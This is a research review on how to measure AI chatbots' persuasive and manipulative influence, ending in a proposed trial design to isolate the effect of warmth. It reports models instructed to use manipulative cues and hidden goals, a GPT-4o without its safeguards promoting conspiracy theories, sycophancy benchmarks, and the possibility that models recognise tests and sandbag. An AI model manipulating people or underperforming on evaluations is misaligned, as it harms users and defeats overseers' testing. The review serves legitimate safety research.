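PersuSafety, a benchmark that Akbulut and colleagues describe in their review of earlier work, tests whether models refuse unethical persuasion tasks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that outside testers ran a similar test on Gemini 3 Pro, with about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and that the model rarely gave an overtly harmful response.

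A refusal test works best when the request is plainly wrong. A request to argue for a driving charge while being kind to a tired carer is ordinary, so a model has no reason to refuse it, however much more persuasive the kindness makes the argument.

A model that will try to persuade people may also get few chances to do so. In the eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues, the chatbot's remarks about basic income reached far fewer people than the researchers expected, even though they had first tested the chatbot on real conversations.

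### How a text score comes about

Other benchmarks test for particular features in a model's replies. Akbulut and colleagues mention several, including DarkBench, which measures manipulative design patterns such as sycophancy and tactics for keeping users in the conversation.

Their own test for Google DeepMind shows how researchers produce a score. They started from the taxonomy by El-Sayed and colleagues and, after consulting outside experts, chose eight "manipulative cues":

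- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- false promises
- false urgency or scarcity
- pressure to conform
- blaming or disparaging an out-group
- making people doubt their own perception
- making people doubt the people and institutions around them

A language model judge then marked any cues in each reply. The score is the share of replies with at least one cue. If two of a chatbot's ten replies appeal to fear and a third combines guilt with false urgency, the chatbot scores 30%.

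"Every time you drive in, a child with asthma pays for it" would probably count as an appeal to guilt. El-Sayed and colleagues list rapport as a mechanism of persuasion, but it is not one of the eight cues, so the warm reply about the driving charge would probably score zero. A chatbot that relied entirely on rapport could therefore score zero too, which is the best possible result.

The judge is also less reliable on subtle cases. It matched expert labels on about 95% of clear examples but agreed with lay raters on only 57% of harder ones. When experts reviewed a few of the hard cases, they agreed only slightly with the judge (0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Their agreement with the lay raters was no better than chance (−0.05). If people can't agree on whether a reply contains a cue, the score depends heavily on whose ratings the judge has learned to imitate.

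Some measures of text cover empathy. The EPITOME scheme scores signs of understanding and concern, and *FIGS* records when a model withholds validation that a user deserves. Adding such a measure to a manipulation test would show how often a model expresses empathy, but not whether that empathy changes anyone's mind.

### Why a high score isn't evidence of influence

Akbulut and colleagues could compare text scores with outcomes for real people. Their nine studies involved 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, who considered public policies, investments or dietary supplements. About a third talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative cues. Another third talked to a version that had the same kind of goal but wasn't told to use the cues and had to avoid deception. The rest read one-sided information cards.

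The researchers counted cues only in the public policy conversations. The table shows the results for that topic.

| Outcome | Told to use cues | Given only the goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies containing a cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | – |
| People who switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| People whose existing view grew much stronger | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| People willing to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
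| People willing to donate | 15% | 15% | 12% |

The first two belief outcomes cover different people. Only those who initially disagreed with the model or the cards could switch sides, and only those who were neutral or already agreed could strengthen their view.

The model used cues more than three times as often when told to, but it was not significantly more persuasive. Scoring the text for such cues captures attempts at manipulation, which can be wrong even when they fail, but it doesn't measure influence.

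The cues may have had some effect that the study missed. The difference in how many people switched sides was about 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6. In the health studies, 55% of people switched sides after talking to the version instructed to manipulate, compared with 41% for the version given only a goal. But people also found the manipulative version more knowledgeable (3.3 against 2.8 out of 5) and more helpful, so it may simply have been better at conversation.

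Among individual cues, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while disparaging an out-group and casting doubt on other sources were associated with more. As with the rapport ratings by Chen and colleagues, these correlations can't show which cues change beliefs, because a model may appeal to fear when someone is already resisting.

### Simulated listeners

Recruiting thousands of people is slow and expensive, so developers often use a second model to play the listener. This also lets them test harsher tactics than they could ethically use on people. Akbulut and colleagues gave their simulated listeners different levels of expertise and resistance, then instructed Gemini to persuade them.

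Gemini used more manipulative cues with these simulated participants than with people. In the simulated conversations, 64.5% of its replies contained one when it was told to use them, and 22.3% when it was not. The researchers suggest that real and simulated participants behave differently in conversation. Harsher prompts might also have contributed. Whatever the cause, a rate from simulated conversations is a poor estimate of how often a model uses such cues with people.

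Simulating how a listener's beliefs change is even harder. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) introduces PersuasionTrace, a system for studying this. In the main set-up, people talked to GPT-5 for four turns about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid", and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 after each of its messages.

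Ratings taken after every message show details that a before-and-after measurement would miss. When the researchers sorted 84 people by how their beliefs moved, 44 had barely changed, shifting about 4 points on average. The other 40 had shifted about 44 points on average, mostly early on, and then partly drifted back. The sorting method produces groups even when people are spread along a continuum, so the division may be less sharp than it looks. Asking people for ratings this often may also influence their answers.

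### How the simulated listener works

Moore and colleagues represent a listener as a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs with a probability for each. Changing one belief changes the others that depend on it.

Suppose the woman in the earlier example is 90% sure that the driving charge would hit carers hard. In a made-up network, the probability that she supports the charge is 20% if this is true and 60% if it is false. Her overall support is:

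0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 60% = 24%

The chatbot then tells her about the exemption, and her certainty that carers would suffer falls to 40%. Her support becomes:

0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 60% = 44%

PersuasionTrace uses simulated listeners that differ in whether they respond mainly to logic, emotion or authority. A language model splits each message into claims, labels the beliefs each claim bears on, and rates how much the claim relies on each kind of appeal. A formula then adjusts the listener's probabilities for those beliefs, and the model writes a reply that fits them.

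The researchers compared this listener with two simpler ones: an ordinary language model playing a person, and the same kind of model with a description of the belief network in its prompt. They used three tests:

- Another language model read 50 conversations of each kind and scored how human the listener seemed, from 0 to 100.
- The researchers compared each listener's final beliefs with those of real people who had started from similar beliefs.
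- They replaced GPT-5 with a script that only repeated that the claim was true or false, and measured whether listeners moved more or less than they did with GPT-5.

| Listener | Human-likeness score | Average error in beliefs (points) | Extra movement with the script (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 80.0 | 15.1 | – |
| Belief network | 81.3 | 14.3 | −6.9 |
| Ordinary model | 64.7 | 14.5 | +7.6 |
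| Ordinary model with network description | 64.2 | 14.5 | +9.8 |

The belief network was rated much more human-like than the ordinary model, but was hardly better at matching real people's final beliefs. The rating also came from a language model, whose judgments may not reflect how people change their minds. For real people, the error is the difference between one person and others with similar starting beliefs, so it measures how much people vary. A simulated listener with a similar error may have captured the typical response without being able to predict an individual's. This comparison used 76 people and a single claim, and Moore and colleagues call it a pilot.

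The script exposed a clearer flaw in the ordinary simulated listeners. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5's arguments moved an ordinary listener by 0.3 points, while the script's repetition moved it by 89. When the researchers ranked the script against five leading models as persuaders, it came second with the ordinary listener, first with the listener given a network description, and last with the belief network. A developer who relied on ordinary simulated listeners could therefore choose, or train, a model that only repeats its claim.

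None of this shows how a simulated listener would respond to warmth. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their network doesn't model trust in the speaker. "How is he doing?" makes no claim about the driving charge, so the network has no obvious belief to adjust. Because of this design, sympathy would probably have little effect on the network, whether or not it works on people. An ordinary model might respond to kind words, but if repetition can persuade it, its response would be weak evidence about people.

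### Google DeepMind's threshold

Some developers treat manipulation as a risk to check before release. The April version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale. The company calls this threshold exploratory. The same version introduces lower warning levels for some other dangers, such as biological weapons, but not for manipulation.

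In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold. In its test of 610 people in the United Kingdom, some talked to a model that was instructed to persuade and given manipulative tactics it could use, while the others read cards. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures. It also used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly more persuasive.

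The report's section on manipulation doesn't give a number for the "alert threshold" that would trigger concern, so outsiders can't tell how far below it the model was. The test could also have missed a modest increase from one model to the next. Even with 421 people per model (the number given for the persuasive condition), a comparison of yes-or-no outcomes would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

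This test measures outcomes, so its results would include any influence from rapport built during a single conversation. It couldn't identify rapport as the cause, because no group talked to a less friendly version that made the same arguments. In the later studies by Akbulut and colleagues, participants rated the chatbot on eight qualities, such as how knowledgeable and enjoyable it was, but not on whether it was warm or made them feel understood.

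One of the eight questions comes close to measuring warmth. People rated whether the chatbot's main priority was "helping me make the best decision for myself", which is a judgment about its intentions. In the policy conversations, the version told to manipulate scored slightly lower on this question than the other version (3.5 against 3.6 out of 5) but was about as persuasive. The difference in scores is too small to show whether seeming well-meaning affects persuasion.

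Companion chatbots largely fall outside these tests. Akbulut and colleagues leave companionship, romance and mental health to future work. Google DeepMind also defines the risk as someone misusing a manipulative model. It is unclear whether it would count as misuse if users of a companion app came to accept its opinions because its developer had made it affectionate.

Results from one country may not apply elsewhere. Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in these controlled studies doesn't necessarily predict everyday behaviour. King also writes that Google DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to test conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, where people may be easier to influence.

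Models might also behave differently when they recognise a test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) considers this possibility, along with deliberate underperformance, in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A model that noticed it was in a persuasion study could also deliberately underperform.

### Other developers and institutes

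xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes an assessment of harmful manipulation, alongside assessments of weapons and cyberattacks. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have all referred to manipulation or related ideas in public documents about their models, as Akbulut and colleagues note. A mention in such a document doesn't mean that a company has measured changes in people's beliefs, let alone the effect of warmth.

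The UK's AI Security Institute has contributed to larger human studies. As Simon points out, its researchers helped run the British trials by Hackenburg and colleagues. Those trials varied rapport through the deep canvassing prompt, but never on its own, so they can't isolate the effect of rapport despite their unusual size.

### What the law asks for

European law on manipulative AI focuses on harm. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, as Akbulut and colleagues summarise it, bans AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It doesn't prescribe a persuasion test. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

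Counting manipulative cues is therefore not enough to show whether a product breaks the ban. Human experiments are more relevant, but researchers can't ethically cause participants significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues used milder outcomes, such as giving up part of a bonus, so someone still has to judge whether similar influence would cause significant harm outside the study. That judgment is especially hard for companion chatbots, because any harm might develop over months of friendly conversation that contains none of the eight cues.

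## How could a test isolate influence that comes through rapport?

A friendly chatbot gives people reasons and treats them kindly at the same time. To find out what the kindness contributes, researchers have to vary the reasons and the kindness separately. The simplest way is to randomly assign people to four groups, which all talk to a chatbot that openly supports a position, such as the driving charge. Two of the groups hear arguments and two don't, and in each pair one chatbot is warm and the other neutral. The woman who drives her father to hospital might get one of these replies:

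| | Neutral tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | "I support the charge. Cameras would read number plates, and drivers could pay online." | "Two hospital trips a week is a lot to carry. I support the charge. Cameras would read number plates, and drivers could pay online." |
| Arguments | "I support the charge. Carers who drive a patient to hospital can register for an exemption." | "Two hospital trips a week is a lot to carry. I support the charge. Carers who drive a patient to hospital can register for an exemption." |

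The chatbot has to state its position even when it gives no arguments, because its warmth can't sway her toward a view she doesn't know it holds. The details about cameras and payment keep it from seeming evasive without giving her a reason to change her mind.

A fifth group could talk about something unrelated, like the control group in the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, to measure how much people's answers change on their own. This group couldn't replace the groups without arguments, because kindness in a chat about gardening is unlikely to affect anyone's view of a road charge.

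### The equation

Everyone rates their support for the charge from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The average change towards the chatbot's side is:

belief change = b0 + b1·A + b2·W + b3·A·W

A is 1 if the chatbot gives arguments and 0 if it doesn't. W is 1 if the chatbot is warm and 0 if it is neutral. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Group | Formula | Average change |
|---|---|---|
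| Neutral, no arguments | b0 | 1 |
| Neutral, arguments | b0 + b1 | 8 |
| Warm, no arguments | b0 + b2 | 2 |
| Warm, arguments | b0 + b1 + b2 + b3 | 11 |

Here b0 is 1, which is the change without arguments or warmth. Arguments in a neutral tone add 7 points (b1). Warmth without arguments adds 1 point (b2), so it persuades a little by itself. With arguments it adds 3 points, 2 more than it does alone, and this extra is b3:

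b3 = (11 − 8) − (2 − 1) = 2

A positive b3 means warmth amplifies the arguments, and a negative one means it weakens them. If the last group had moved by only 7 points, b3 would be (7 − 8) − (2 − 1) = −2. Warmth would then persuade people slightly on its own but make a good argument less persuasive.

Every group in the flood-barrier experiment heard arguments, so the experiment could measure only the sum b2 + b3. That sum matters most to a company whose chatbot always gives reasons, but estimating b2 and b3 separately would show more about how warmth works. A large b2 would mean that people agree with a kind speaker who has given them no reason to, which is hard to call rational persuasion. A positive b3 is more ambiguous because it could come from closer attention to the arguments or from easier acceptance of them. Testing weak arguments as well as strong ones would help distinguish these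 two explanations.

### Keeping the content the same

Researchers can't write every reply to a live conversation in advance, but they can use two models to generate the replies. The first model reads the participant's message and drafts a neutral reply using arguments from a fixed list. For the warm groups, the second model rewrites the draft in a warm tone and keeps every fact.

The model that drafts the replies shouldn't be told which group the participant is in, because that might change its arguments. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested warnings about a persuasive chatbot on 1,500 people in the United Kingdom, in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, the server that ran the chatbot never received the participant's group. In the four-group design, the conversation history given to the drafting model should also contain its own neutral drafts, not the warm versions.

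Rewriting changes more than tone. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors, whichever quality they had told it to change. If only the warm replies were rewritten, they might also be more polished. *RATE* addresses this by rewriting twice. For the neutral groups, the second model would write a warm version and then turn it back into a neutral one, so that both the warm and neutral groups read rewritten text and the extra polish cancels out.

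This works if the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions and affect readers equally whatever the tone. The first condition fails if, for example, the model adds words when it makes a reply warmer but doesn't remove them on the way back. Reber and colleagues also developed the method to study reward models, not people. So the system should still check each reply before the participant sees it:

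- **Claims.** The warm and neutral versions should contain the same claims, with the same degree of certainty. "The trip should take less time" is weaker than "the trip will take less time".
- **Length.** Sympathy adds words, so the neutral version may need filler, such as "Here is some information that may be relevant to your question."
- **Readability.** The two versions should be equally easy to read, which they weren't in the flood-barrier experiment.

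A test needs to match replies on the claims that are concrete, checkable and relevant to the participant's belief, because counting all claims is too crude. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, used language models to extract the claims from conversations about conspiracy theories. They found about 35 per conversation, of which only 12 or 13 met all three criteria.

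When a reply fails a check, the system should write another one. Researchers shouldn't discard failed conversations at the end, because failures may be more common with certain participants or in one tone, and the remaining groups would no longer be comparable. They should also keep the wait for every reply the same, since replies that need more rewrites would otherwise take longer to appear.

Researchers should also fix the number of turns. Empathy might persuade partly by getting people to confide things the chatbot can use in its arguments, but a fixed list of arguments prevents this. Researchers could measure this effect by adding two groups, one warm and one neutral, and letting the chatbot choose its own arguments in both. If warmth increases persuasion more in these groups than with the fixed list, the likely reason is that the warm chatbot learned more about people or made better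 use of what it learned.

### When kindness changes the message

Researchers who count checkable claims would classify "It makes sense that you'd oppose this" as pure tone, because it contains none. But validation can sound like agreement. If the warm chatbot then persuades people less, the apparent agreement may be the reason, rather than the warmth.

A separate group of readers could catch this problem before the trial. They would read single replies and estimate, from 0 to 100, how strongly the writer supports the charge. If they rate the neutral replies at 85 and the warm ones at 70, the rewriting has weakened the chatbot's position, and the instructions need revising.

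The trial could also compare two kinds of warmth. One chatbot would sympathise with something outside the dispute, such as the strain of two hospital trips a week. The other would validate the objection itself. If only the second kind reduced persuasion, the cause would probably be that the chatbot seemed to agree with the objection.

I doubt that anyone can or should remove all the content from empathy. Even expressing concern for someone's father suggests that the speaker means well. The aim is to keep the chatbot's argument for the charge the same, so that the main difference is the impression the chatbot makes.

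Researchers also need to know whether people noticed the warmth. Kadambi and colleagues asked for ratings after every two exchanges. This is useful in a pilot, where it can help researchers choose a tone that people find neither cold nor friendly. In the main trial, the questions should come after the final belief rating because they might make people wonder why the chatbot is being so nice.

### How many people would it take?

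Suppose researchers want to detect a 2-point difference between a warm and a neutral group. They use the usual 5% significance test and want an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists. The number of people they need in each group is:

n = 2 × SD² × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ difference²

SD is the standard deviation. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With an SD of 20 points:

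n = 2 × 20² × 2.80² ÷ 2² ≈ 1,570

That makes about 3,140 people in total. Detecting a 2-point interaction (b3) is harder, because it combines four averages instead of two and each has its own random error. The 2 at the start of the formula becomes a 4:

n = 4 × 20² × 2.80² ÷ 2² ≈ 3,140

With four groups, the trial needs about 12,560 people. Halving the effect quadruples the sample, so detecting a 1-point interaction would take more than 50,000. That is a large sample but not unreasonable for the field, since the British trials of political persuasion had nearly 77,000 people.

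An SD of 20 is realistic only if the analysis uses people's starting opinions. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, final ratings had an SD of 27.1. When they planned it, they assumed that starting opinions would explain 45% of the variance. If so, the SD that remains is:

27.1 × √(1 − 0.45) ≈ 20.1

Without the starting opinions, the two-group comparison would need about 2,880 people per group instead of 1,570.

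A company may be more interested in showing that warmth makes no important difference. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test, deciding in advance that an effect of less than 3.7 points would count as negligible. Labeling the chatbot as an AI changed persuasion by 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08, so they could rule out effects larger than 3.7 points. If warmth had no true effect, researchers would need about 1,710 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point effect.

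Researchers should also spread the participants over many issues, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did with 60. Twelve thousand conversations about a single road charge would give a precise answer for that charge but wouldn't show whether the result holds for other issues.

### Why asking about trust afterwards isn't enough

If the warm chatbot persuades more people, the next question is whether it did so by raising trust. The usual method is to ask people how much they trusted the chatbot and then fit two equations:

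trust = a0 + a·W

belief change = c0 + c·W + d·trust

The effect of warmth that runs through trust is supposed to equal a × d. If warmth raised trust by half a point (a = 0.5) and each extra point of trust went with 4 more points of belief change (d = 4), the estimated effect through trust would be 0.5 × 4 = 2 points.

The problem is with d, because the researchers randomised the tone but not trust. Some people both trust chatbots and change their minds easily because they are agreeable or don't care about the issue, and that alone would make d positive. Being persuaded may also have led some participants in the flood-barrier experiment to report more trust, since they rated their trust after making their decision.

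Warmth may also change several things at once. If it makes people both trust the chatbot and enjoy the conversation, but the researchers measure only trust, they will attribute some of enjoyment's effect to trust. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, nearly all published mediation analyses have this bias.

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, set out what has to be true for the method to work. They call the assumption sequential ignorability, and it has two parts. The tone must be as good as random, which random assignment guarantees. Then, among people who heard the same tone and had the same measured characteristics beforehand, trust must also be as good as random. In symbols, the second part is:

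Y(t′, m) ⊥ M(t) | T = t, X = x

Y(t′, m) is the belief a person would end up with given tone t′ and trust level m, and M(t) is the trust that person would have under tone t. X is what the researchers measured beforehand, and ⊥ means "is independent of". Randomising the tone doesn't make this independence hold.

Imai and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which 136 students watched a news report about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One version presented the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. Students who saw the public order version cared more about public order and were less tolerant of the rally. Their concern for public order may not have caused the lower tolerance, because a student's political ideology could affect both. Imai and colleagues recommend calculating how strong such a hidden influence would have to be to overturn the result. Measuring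 ideology beforehand would also help. Neither remedy deals well with factors that the treatment itself changes, such as how long people talk to a warm chatbot.

There is a stranger problem. Imai (2022), in *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms*, gives a case in which the treatment raises the intermediate variable on average, and the intermediate variable raises the outcome on average, but the effect that runs through it is negative. It could happen like this with ten people:

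| People | Effect of warmth on trust | Effect of trust on agreement | Effect of warmth through trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 6 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Average | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

Trust makes most of these people agree more, but warmth doesn't change their trust. Warmth raises trust only in the people who agree less when they trust the chatbot, perhaps because they relax and stop reading. The average effect of warmth through trust is therefore negative, but multiplying the average effect of warmth on trust by the average effect of trust on agreement gives +0.04.

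### What randomising trust would add

Researchers can raise or lower someone's trust, though they can't set it to a chosen level. In one part of the trial, they would randomise only the chatbot's tone. In the other, they would also randomly show some people an accurate record of how often the chatbot had been right. Comparing people who saw the record with people who didn't would show whether raising trust changes beliefs, without relying on differences in how trusting people already are.

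This is a version of what Imai calls a parallel design, and it still assumes that trust has the same effect in warm and neutral conversations. It also assumes that the record affects beliefs only through trust, and that trust that comes from a good record works the same way as trust that comes from kindness. The last assumption is doubtful, because trust isn't the same as rapport.

A more modest approach is to vary parts of the conversation instead of trying to trace the psychological process behind persuasion. *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* recommends an approach of this kind, called implicit-mediation analysis. To study empathy, one chatbot could acknowledge feelings, another could paraphrase what the person said, and a third could ask questions. If only the chatbot that asked questions changed people's minds, that would be useful to know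 even if nobody could say exactly why.

A test could also use warnings to isolate this influence. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told people about the chatbot's goal and instructions, including its instruction to hide the goal, the chatbot's effect fell from about 13 points to 6.3. People also felt 5 points colder towards it on a 100-point scale. Giving the same warning to half of each group would show whether suspicion weakens the effect of warmth.

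### What else to measure

The trial should include both true and false claims, with separate results for each. In the first experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief in conspiracy theories by 13.6 points when arguing for them and lowered belief by 12.1 points when arguing against them. If warmth adds 3 points to the acceptance of true claims and nothing to false ones, it helps people, but if it adds 3 points to both, it makes them more credulous. A trial that used only true claims would show the same 3-point gain in either case.

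A chatbot can mislead people with true statements. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it still raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 4.6 points. The test should therefore label both the chatbot's individual sentences and the conclusion it argues for as true or false.

Counterarguing is worth measuring because one theory holds that empathy lowers people's defences. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked people whether they had looked for flaws in the chatbot's arguments, argued against its points in their heads, or thought of information that contradicted it. These questions can pick up silent resistance, which a count of typed objections would miss. But people answered them after giving their final opinion, so the answers have the same weakness as late trust ratings. They can show that a warm tone reduced counterarguing, but not that the reduction changed people's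 minds.

The test should measure real choices because beliefs predict them poorly. In the last experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, people wrote a social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. The share of people willing to post against a conspiracy theory rose by 22 percentage points after the chatbot argued against it, but the share willing to post in favour rose by at most 9 points after it argued in favour, even with models that changed beliefs about as much in both directions. These posts were still hypothetical, so a real petition would be better. People should be able to choose between a petition for the charge and one against it, whereas Akbulut and colleagues offered each person only the petition that matched their final opinion.

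A follow-up survey would show whether the effect lasts, but it would be expensive. According to a referee's summary of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, about a third of the effect of talking to a chatbot about an election remained after a month. If a 2-point effect of warmth shrank by the same proportion, detecting the remainder would take nine times as many people as detecting the original effect, or about 14,000 per group. A smaller follow-up could still show whether the chatbot's overall effect had lasted. Researchers would have to check that people from the warm groups weren't more likely to return for the follow-up.

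Finally, an average could hide a large effect on people who are lonely or distressed. Researchers should measure loneliness before the conversation, since a kind chatbot might change people's answers. They should also recruit lonely people deliberately. To detect a 2-point difference in warmth's effect between lonely people and everyone else, a trial needs about 6,300 people per tone if half are lonely, but about 17,400 if only a tenth are. Researchers can't assign loneliness at random, so a difference might be due to age, health or experience with chatbots.

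### Testing false claims on people who may be vulnerable

The most useful people to test are also the ones a test could most easily hurt. A lonely person may believe a kind chatbot's false claim, and may be upset to learn that the kindness was part of an experiment.

Inventing the subject reduces the first risk. Akbulut and colleagues used made-up investment funds and food supplements, and a false belief about a supplement that doesn't exist can't do much damage. But inventing the subject also makes the test less realistic. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbots, had a similar limitation. It left out extreme and high-stakes situations to protect participants, and acknowledges that it may therefore have underestimated the effects of manipulation.

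Telling people exactly what the chatbot is trying to do can halve its effect, so a consent form that fully disclosed this would change what the test measures. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told people only that information in the study might not be accurate. As long as every group reads the same wording, the comparison between warm and neutral chatbots remains fair, though the difference may be smaller than it would be without a warning.

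Their debriefing is a good example to follow. After the final questions, people who had talked to a chatbot that promoted a conspiracy theory read that it might have used false or invented information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the transcript and rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed people with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz.

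The result is reassuring, but it is an average of ratings people gave right after the correction. Some may have kept the false belief or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. A trial with lonely people should ask again some weeks later and correct any false belief that has come back. It also needs a way to reach people who close the window before the debriefing. The debriefing should cover the tone as well as the facts, explaining that the chatbot's warmth was randomly assigned and that it wasn't foolish to like the chatbot.

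Yazan and colleagues did not debrief participants in the flood-barrier experiment or ever tell them that the assistant had instructions to argue against the experts. They judged the risk low because the scenario was fictional. Withholding this information is defensible in that case, but it wouldn't be if the experiment tried to change a lonely person's beliefs about her own health.

I would start by testing the general public with claims about invented topics. If warmth did not make people believe more false claims, and the trial was large enough to rule out a modest effect, there would be less reason to expose vulnerable people to false claims. If warmth did have this effect, researchers could first test lonely people with true claims only. People in acute distress shouldn't take part in either trial, and someone qualified should be available to help participants who become upset.

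### Comparing a warm-trained model with its original

The same equation can test a model that a company has trained to be warm, where W is 0 for the original model and 1 for the retrained one. But training can change what a model says as well as how it says it, and a simple comparison of the two models would mix these effects.

A rewriter can separate them. Each model decides on the content of its replies, and the rewriter then puts them into either the original's tone or the warm one. With invented numbers, the average belief change might be:

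| Source of the content | Original tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8 | 10 |
| Warm-trained model | 6 | 8 |

The original model and the warm model, each in its own tone, both move people by 8 points, because the warm tone adds 2 points and the retrained model's weaker arguments take 2 away. A company that made only this comparison would wrongly conclude that the training had no effect on persuasion. A later version that kept the warm tone and repaired the arguments would be more persuasive than the original.

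The company should also include a neutral control, a copy of the model given the same amount of training on ordinary replies. In some conversations, neither model should be told to argue for a position. People would bring questions they already had wrong ideas about, and researchers would measure how many of those ideas they still held afterward.

To study rapport that builds over time, researchers could give people either the warm model or the original for four weeks of ordinary use. Everyone would then have the same kind of conversation about the driving charge, with the same arguments in the same neutral tone. Because the wording would not differ, any difference in persuasion would come from the person's history with the chatbot. A sudden loss of warmth might put off people who were used to it, so half of each group should have the final conversation in a warm tone instead. Researchers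 would also have to include people who stopped using the chatbot in their results, because those who stay with a warm chatbot for a month may be the ones who were easiest to persuade.
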